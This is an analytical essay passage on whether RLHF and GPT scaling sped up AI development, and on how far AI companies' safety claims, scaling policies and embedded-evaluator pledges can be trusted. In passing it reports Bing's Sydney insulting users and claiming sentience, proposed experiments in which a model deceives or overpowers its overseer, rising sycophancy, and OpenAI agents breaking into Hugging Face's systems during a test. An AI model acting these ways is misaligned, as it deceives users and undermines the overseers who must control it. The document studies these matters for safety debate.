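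In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on early language models as well as RLHF, had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in that period, but not among the top 10. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, which is consistent with a few days, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. These guesses cover only his own contribution, so they don't contradict an estimate of several weeks for ChatGPT, which many other people helped to build.

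### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 partly tests RLHF's effect, since OpenAI used a reward model only for the second. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One participant in the thread, who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year, noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003.

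Another participant had the opposite impression, having found text-davinci-002's conversation unimpressive in small, informal Turing tests but ChatGPT's qualitatively better on the day it came out. A third thought ChatGPT was roughly as good as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier. If both are right, the improvement in conversation came with text-davinci-003, which, unlike text-davinci-002, used RLHF.

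These are a few people's impressions. Both text-davinci models used a newer base model than the original GPT-3, so the first improvement reflects both a better base model and better fine-tuning. OpenAI may also have changed other things besides the fine-tuning method for text-davinci-003.

A more basic problem is that text-davinci-002 also depended on reviewers' ratings. If it was nearly as good as its successor, the reward model added little, but OpenAI may still have needed the ratings. Christiano's claim was about training on good dialogues, and text-davinci-002 wasn't a pure example of that.

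OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries gives Habryka some support, because RLHF did much better there than imitation. But summarizing is only one task, and the case of ChatGPT depends on whether a less polished chatbot would also have excited the public. One participant thought a chatbot built with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed a journalist or investor about as much.

The average quality of answers may also be the wrong thing to compare. Another participant guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well they can prevent bad answers. Christiano accepted that supervised fine-tuning was worse than RLHF, but he thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

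### Sydney as a natural experiment

About two weeks after Christiano's post, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot for its search engine with the internal code name Sydney. It argued with users, insulted them and, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4 Powered Bing Chat Still Crazy?*, claimed to be sentient. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Willison cites Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, who speculated that OpenAI had given Microsoft an advanced model but not its RLHF data, and that Microsoft had hurried to release the chatbot before Google could launch a rival.

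Habryka saw this as a test of his disagreement with Christiano. If the theory was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the best alternative to RLHF and produced a chatbot he called economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

Later information supports much of the theory. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4. According to gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it integrated OpenAI's GPT model into Bing*, Microsoft executive Jordi Ribas wrote that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its new model in the summer of 2022. OpenAI kept fine-tuning GPT-4 for months afterward. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 that needed more training.

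It is less certain that the February version of Bing Chat lacked RLHF. Sarah Bird of Microsoft said the company had prepared the model with fine-tuning, simulated hostile conversations and automatic classification of the results, but she didn't mention reinforcement learning. Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Bing Chat, mentioned RLHF on 1 March while explaining some new settings. This suggests that Microsoft was using RLHF by then, as Habryka had predicted, but it doesn't establish whether the February version used it. The Journal's sources spoke of more training without saying what kind. The best guess is that the February version had little or no RLHF, but this is based partly on what people didn't mention.

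Even if the February version had no RLHF, Sydney would be a poor test of RLHF's effect, because it differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a larger base model may have made such behaviour harder to remove. Sydney could also search the web, and the reports it found of its own strange conversations may have encouraged more of them.

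A participant in Christiano's thread pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had done Sydney's supervised training badly. Habryka found this plausible but was sceptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more seriously than ChatGPT did if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

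Sydney was also viable in practice. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, soon began to relax the limit, and kept the product running. Parakhin said most conversations lasted only one to three exchanges, so many users would never have seen the worst behaviour. Still, a company with less money or a more nervous board might have withdrawn it. Sydney is fairly good evidence that a chatbot without much RLHF could embarrass its maker if rushed, but weak evidence that such a chatbot would have failed if developed carefully.

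### Would others have adopted RLHF soon anyway?

Christiano thought RLHF was certain to come sooner or later, because as language models became more useful, more people would have a commercial reason to train them to do what users wanted. He also argued that if nobody had adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, in which case RLHF can't have made much difference.

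This argument shows that RLHF's effect was limited in time, but the effect could still have been large. If others would have needed three more years to develop a valuable method, its inventors sped up progress in that area by up to three years.

Habryka objected that defenders of RLHF had been inconsistent. Over the previous two years, he said, people had told him that their work on RLHF mattered because it might not happen without them, but now they were excusing its commercial effects by saying it would have happened anyway. He also recalled Christiano arguing that a lack of RLHF was unlikely to be holding back commercial products, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering.

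Christiano answered that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner. Developing RLHF early let his team start earlier on the harder problems that came next, but it also brought forward any harm. The benefits and harms are then both matters of timing, and the question is which were larger. This is consistent, but it means he can't dismiss the harms by arguing that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, while still counting the benefits in full.

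Other laboratories' behaviour doesn't show how long the delay would have been. DeepMind and Anthropic both had RLHF working before ChatGPT made it famous, so they didn't need ChatGPT's success to persuade them, but neither invented it independently. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. One of Sparrow's developers was Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model work on RLHF. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI.

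Christiano applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT. He thought people had underestimated language models and would have realized it by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT led to extra spending at a rate of $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect 15 weeks later, then ChatGPT added only about $3 billion in total.

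Microsoft's plans make it more likely that a race would have started early even without ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, Microsoft was already adding OpenAI's technology to Bing when OpenAI told it that ChatGPT was coming. But Hao reports that it was ChatGPT that alarmed Google's leaders. A new version of Bing might not have alarmed them as much, and Microsoft might have taken longer to launch it without ChatGPT's success.

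### Did earlier alarm make up for the speed-up?

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have delayed progress less than it seems, because it would have created an overhang, a gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do. People would have underestimated language models for longer and spent less on them. Once they noticed what the models could do, they would have increased their spending faster and from a lower starting point.

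For example, Christiano would much rather have developers reach transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. If the most anyone could afford is $100 billion, developers who have reached $1 billion can still quickly increase their spending a hundredfold, while those who have reached $10 billion can increase it only tenfold. He thought effects like this cancelled most of the benefit of going slower.

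He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, because they could then study real failures. He added in his later footnote that a week's delay in 2018 would have gained little, since few people were working to reduce the risk then.

The argument depends on people using the warning well. Alarm can lead governments to regulate AI and researchers to study its dangers, but it can also lead companies to spend more on it. Habryka was more worried about the increased spending. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the smaller laboratories that had led the field, and thought their commitment to AI would make regulation harder to pass. Another participant thought large companies might support regulation, since they can afford to comply with it and smaller competitors often can't. They also expected sudden advances to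 make the public more willing to accept limits on AI.

The overhang argument is also weaker if spending doesn't fully catch up. Building data centres and training engineers takes years, so a field that starts later may stay behind for some time. Holding back RLHF would then have delayed AI development somewhat, although Christiano could still argue that the extra time was worth less than time spent with more advanced systems.

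### The larger effect of training language models

Christiano conceded that critics had a better argument against safety researchers for helping to train language models at all than for working on RLHF. He didn't say that he accepted the argument, and he didn't separately estimate how much that help sped up AI development.

Habryka similarly guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, although he thought both mattered a great deal. If he is right, an estimate that covers only RLHF leaves out the larger effect of OpenAI's work. People with safety motives, such as Amodei, may be responsible for some of that effect. But other leaders also backed GPT-3, so it is hard to say how much later OpenAI would have trained such a model without him.

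### Reinforcement learning since 2023

Reinforcement learning has become much more important to AI capabilities since Christiano and Habryka's argument, but much of the improvement comes from rewards that don't rely on people comparing answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a base model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. The reward came from a program that checked the model's final answers.

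Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that base models could solve at least as many problems as the trained versions when both had many attempts at each one. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions that the base model could already find. Researchers at Nvidia later reported that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the base model never found.

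None of this shows whether Habryka was right about ChatGPT. He argued that human preferences had made a chatbot good enough to attract investment, whereas DeepSeek's result concerns automatic checks on mathematics. That result also doesn't refute Christiano's claim that RLHF makes AI more useful without adding much to the capabilities that create risk. The experiments that Spelda and Stritecky cited, in which a little extra training undid a model's alignment, fit Christiano's claim fairly well.

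RLHF may still have had an indirect effect. To use it, laboratories had to learn how to run reinforcement learning on large language models, and some of their software and experience was probably useful for the later methods. If RLHF brought those methods forward by even a few months, it sped up capabilities by more than Christiano's estimate of a few days, and possibly by more than the 4–8 weeks that Habryka's figures imply. Neither estimate includes this effect. The problem of replaceability applies here too, though, because even without RLHF, mathematicians and programmers would have had an obvious use for models that could check their way to a right answer.

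## What a method's origins say about the credibility of safety claims

The history of GPT and RLHF also affects whether to believe AI companies today when they say that they would hold back a dangerous model, that their tests are thorough and that their concern is genuine. Outsiders can't inspect motives, so they judge by track record. If researchers gave safety reasons for earlier work and that work brought powerful AI closer, their next safety claim deserves less trust. The argument applies even if no one lied, because researchers who sincerely overestimate how much their projects help safety are also a poor guide to the value of the next one.

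### The case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported teams at the research programme AI Safety Camp, made the argument at length in a 2025 essay. It is about eight people who worked together at OpenAI, most of them on GPT-2 or GPT-3, and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. Ellen calls them "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI and gave flawed reasons why this would make it safer.

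According to Ellen, the people who scaled GPT had three reasons: others would do it anyway, a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe, and delay would create a hardware overhang. In an overhang, chips become cheap and plentiful while developers hold back, until somebody uses a huge number at once and AI improves too abruptly for anyone to adapt. Ellen answers that heavy use of chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, and that a developer with no interest in safety could offer the same excuse.

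The group's publications are harder to reconcile with a safety motive. Ellen asks why, if the aim was to get ahead and use the time for safety, the group would tell competitors how to follow. A commenter under *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* made a similar complaint about the company as a whole, arguing that a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first would not have sent centrifuge designs to Germany.

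Ellen thinks Anthropic then repeated the pattern. In April 2023 the press obtained Anthropic's pitch to investors, which proposed spending a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI at the time. People who had supported Anthropic as a cautious alternative to OpenAI learned of the plan from a journalist.

Ellen says the essay is not a balanced analysis. It gives almost no weight to Anthropic's technical safety research, partly because Ellen doubts that anyone can control AGI well enough to keep it safe. On that assumption, no safety research at a leading company could make up for faster progress, so a reader who rejects the assumption has to weigh the record again. Ellen also takes much of the account of OpenAI from Hao's book, so the essay and the book are not independent sources for it. Ellen cites the abstract of the 2017 paper on human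 feedback to show that the researchers cared about usefulness, but doesn't mention that the introduction discusses misalignment.

Ellen's evidence is better on effects than on intentions. That may be enough for the argument about trust, since someone deciding whether to support an AI company needs to know what its projects tend to lead to.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, biologists give a virus or bacterium new abilities, sometimes making it more contagious or deadly, to prepare for such a strain. Critics fear that a lab leak could start the pandemic the work was meant to prevent.

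The commenter who argued with Christiano in January 2023 thought some of Christiano's plans had the same flaw. Christiano wanted researchers to create small examples of the failures he feared, such as a model that behaves well in training and acts against its overseers once it can get away with it. The commenter said people justify gain-of-function research with the same arguments, and that too few of them are pessimistic enough about how their own plans might fail.

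Christiano replied that most of these experiments produce nothing that would be dangerous if it leaked. Researchers can take a weak model, give it an even weaker overseer, and watch whether it learns to overpower that overseer. The model becomes no more able to threaten anyone outside the experiment. He thought seeing this happen would persuade many machine-learning researchers that a stronger AI might do the same to stronger overseers. He accepted that other experiments carry real risk, such as fine-tuning a model to find out how close it is to a dangerous skill. For those, he would weigh the risks against the benefits, because he thought it would be worse never to check AI systems that could cause a catastrophe if they misbehaved.

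His reply works for the experiments he described, but the comparison fits the scaling of GPT much better. Larger language models are more capable, and OpenAI and its customers used them outside the laboratory. On scaling, Christiano was closer to the critics. Commenting on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI and had not adequately considered this cost, although many safety-minded employees had objected to particular decisions. He believed there was a hardware overhang, and thought avoiding it was worth more than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But he thought other costs of speed were larger still, including lost time for the field of AI safety to grow.

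### An insider's defence of OpenAI

In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He wrote that about half the staff were researchers, with roughly 100 working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, which puts about a fifth of the researchers on alignment. His impression, not based on a survey, was that only a minority of employees would give reducing existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future, as their main reason for joining.

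He said these things to readers who mostly wanted OpenAI to do more on safety, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. His praise of the company's leaders is weaker evidence, since Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft. He thought the leaders cared about existential risk and that OpenAI's alignment work was much more than a token effort. In his view, they disagreed with outside safety researchers mainly about facts, such as how suddenly AI would improve, and would change course if the evidence was clear enough. He also said OpenAI released models to earn money and to learn about safety, and that it should put more of its effort into alignment.

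Some readers disputed even the number of people working on safety at OpenAI. One guessed that it was equivalent to about ten full-time staff, because they counted both InstructGPT and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to answer questions by searching the web, as capabilities research. Both projects used human feedback, so the size of OpenAI's alignment staff depended on the old dispute over what counts as alignment.

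Another reader rewrote the post as a defence of the tobacco company Philip Morris, whose employees also hadn't joined mainly to reduce the harm from smoking. Another commenter thought the parody went too far but had a point. This commenter said Hilton had corrected beliefs that hardly anyone held, so he seemed to answer OpenAI's critics but hadn't. For instance, he had shown that OpenAI knew about the danger of a race, but the critics' complaint was that it knew and was making the race worse.

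In March 2026, Hilton added a note to his 2022 post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, saying that many of its claims were no longer true and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that when he left OpenAI, a little over a year before that article, he signed an agreement not to disparage the company or disclose the agreement itself. He signed only to avoid losing equity he had already earned. A commenter under the 2022 post had warned that if such agreements were common, outsiders could learn very little from former employees' silence.

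He didn't say he had been wrong about everything in 2022, and the company may have changed more than his judgement did. But anyone who relied on his view of the leaders' motives would have had to revise that view within a few years. The staff numbers for OpenAI in 2022 are still about as accurate as they ever were.

### Why origins may not matter

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising. Whether that is correct doesn't depend on whether the team cared about safety or only about sales. Likewise, Christiano's worries about catastrophe don't make RLHF any better at preventing one.

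The objection is strongest when better evidence is available. When nobody can test a claim directly, it is reasonable to consider who is making it and what they stand to gain, as courts do with witnesses, though neither proves the claim true or false.

Defenders of the researchers also point out that some sincere motives are well documented, and one critic had to accept this in the discussion of Hilton's post. He had written that all of OpenAI's RLHF research was "basically capabilities work" under the name of alignment, and that it would make alignment harder because it "directly selects for deception". He suspected that the researchers had wanted prestigious, well-paid jobs and had thought of the safety reasons later. When others objected, he said he would be proved wrong if someone on the team had thought AI might well cause human extinction, believed that RLHF made this less likely, and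 chosen the work for that reason.

Christiano then described talking to the WebGPT researchers early in their project, when they were asking whether it was too risky. He had told them that the case for risk was weak, and he believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if the case had been stronger. The critic apologised and withdrew the charge of bad faith. He still thought that RLHF made alignment harder, because his reasons for that opinion did not depend on the researchers' motives.

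Another defence is that safety researchers need capable models to study. The same critic tried to put this view fairly by comparing AI development to chip manufacturing. Engineers began with parts about a millimetre across and shrank them a little at a time, solving the few new problems each step produced before going on. Nobody could have worked out all the problems of a modern chip factory in advance, and a first attempt at today's sizes would have failed in too many ways at once to learn from. On this view, developers could likewise make AI stronger in small steps and fix what goes wrong.

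He didn't accept the conclusion. He argued that people are good at solving problems by trial and error, so if that is enough for AI, humanity would probably have survived anyway. He thought the research that matters is for the case where each system looks fine until it is too late to correct the problem. Others in the discussion expected at least some warning signs before that point, such as AI systems seeking power.

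Even if the chip-makers' approach is right, it doesn't fully support what OpenAI and Anthropic have done. It justifies studying the strongest models that exist, and perhaps taking a small step beyond them, but GPT-3 was a much larger step.

### Which claims depend on motive

One of Hilton's critics had a good reason to discuss motives despite the difficulty. The critic wanted to know what people at OpenAI would do once they had extremely powerful AI, and thought this would depend on what they wanted. Another participant objected that it was uncharitable to claim such insight into colleagues, several of whom obviously cared about safety.

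The critic's reason applies to promises. If a company says it will withhold a model that proves dangerous, outsiders can't test that promise until such a model exists, which may be too late to help them. The same is true when a company asks for discretion, for example to decide in private whether a model is safe enough to release. A company that doesn't care about safety is unlikely to keep a safety promise that costs it money, though sincere leaders can also fail to keep one if they lose their jobs or run out of money.

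If a developer reports that training made a model invent facts less often, other people can check the result by repeating the test, provided they can use the model from before and after that training. The developer's motive still affects which tests it runs and which results it publishes. An accurate figure can mislead if the developer ran ten tests and reported only the best result, so independent testers need to choose some of the tests themselves.

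A company's promises are easier to judge once keeping them means giving something up. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Anthropic seems to have given up a chance to be first. This counts in its favour, although the account is the company's own and outsiders can't tell whether the early model was ready for the public.

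Ellen's essay also gives an example on the other side. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into safety levels and sets stricter precautions for more dangerous ones. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it had a model at level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 as a level 3 model without having publicly defined level 4. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Companies may have good reasons to revise a policy written before they had much experience, but a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can revise it shortly before it takes effect.

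### Does a safety test measure safety?

A company can also mislead people with accurate measurements if its safety test measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, and it examines which tests make this easy.

They first gave each of 26 chatbot models a capability score. They combined each model's results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighting the tests so that the scores differed as much as possible among the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and a negative figure that more capable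 models tend to do worse on safety.

| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages; used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as another language model judges it | 78.7% |
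| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore raise its scores on several of these safety tests just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a bias test that includes questions with clear answers only as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Results on the questions with clear answers closely follow capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

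Chatbot Arena is the most relevant benchmark for RLHF because both rely on people choosing between replies. The correlation between its scores and capability supports the critics who say that aligning a model with people's preferences is hard to tell apart from making a better product. More capable models also flattered users more, which suggests that sycophancy won't disappear as models improve.

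These correlations compare different models, so they don't show that a training method failed to make a particular model safer. OpenAI's main comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3 used versions of the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score can help compare methods on one model, but across models it mostly shows which are more accurate, with a correlation of 95.5%. They also warn that a low correlation shows only that a test measures something other than general capability, not that the test is good.

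Their conclusion about scalable oversight is more debatable. They found that two question sets common in this research, QuALITY and the graduate-level science set GPQA, are capability tests. But a researcher can use hard questions without treating the score as a measure of safety. In a debate experiment, for example, the useful figure is how much more often a person picks the right answer after hearing both sides. A claim of progress on oversight should rest on that increase, and the researcher would have to show that it doesn't come simply from using a better model.

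### Promises to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In 2023, a month after joining a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, Christiano had praised responsible scaling policies, partly because he thought they made a pause more likely. He had also said that voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation.

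Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the change removed the restraint when competitors are closest and the temptation to hurry is greatest. It may also have made the policy more honest, if the company would never have paused while a rival was catching up. Readers who trusted the pledge because of the founders' sincerity would have been no better protected than those who thought the founders were cynical.

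In September Amodei called for slower development of advanced AI, after researchers had left his company and warned of the technology's dangers, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). His call may come from the same beliefs as his 2019 argument for scaling as fast as possible, since that argument assumed that OpenAI would use its lead to be careful. Critics can reply that he helped create the race he now wants to slow. Both readings are hard to test, because a company can sincerely support a slower pace for everyone and still keep up with its rivals until they agree to slow down.

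### Letting outsiders look

Amodei's proposal also included a promise that outsiders can check, which was to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This fits Christiano's argument in 2023 that outside accountability is reasonable because people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and because much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its systems and responds to warnings. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, says such testing could not have caught the problem behind a July incident in which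 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, because the problem had appeared much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators with inside access try to confirm or refute them, then report publicly. For instance, a company's claim that it monitors every internal use of its models would require much less trust if an independent evaluator had looked for gaps in the monitoring. But the evaluators must be free to publish what they find.

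Companies and evaluators soon disagreed about evaluators' freedom to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information without seeking to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

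Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, but the details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If readers at least know that a company's report leaves out something important, they can discount its claims accordingly.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. This is better evidence than the promise was, and METR's reports will be stronger evidence if they include findings that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

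Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator was less reassuring. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, and would pay it directly for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work honestly, but it could lose money if it upsets Anthropic.

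The dispute reached OpenAI's own staff. The company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reports. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, so even a mistaken fear of dismissal would make the evaluators' reports less reliable.

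OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's 12 September pledge because they didn't give assessors employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later, weaker commitment, a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped that this was a first stage and that fuller access would follow. Anyone can check whether it does by comparing later agreements with the pledge, without having to judge whether Altman was sincere.
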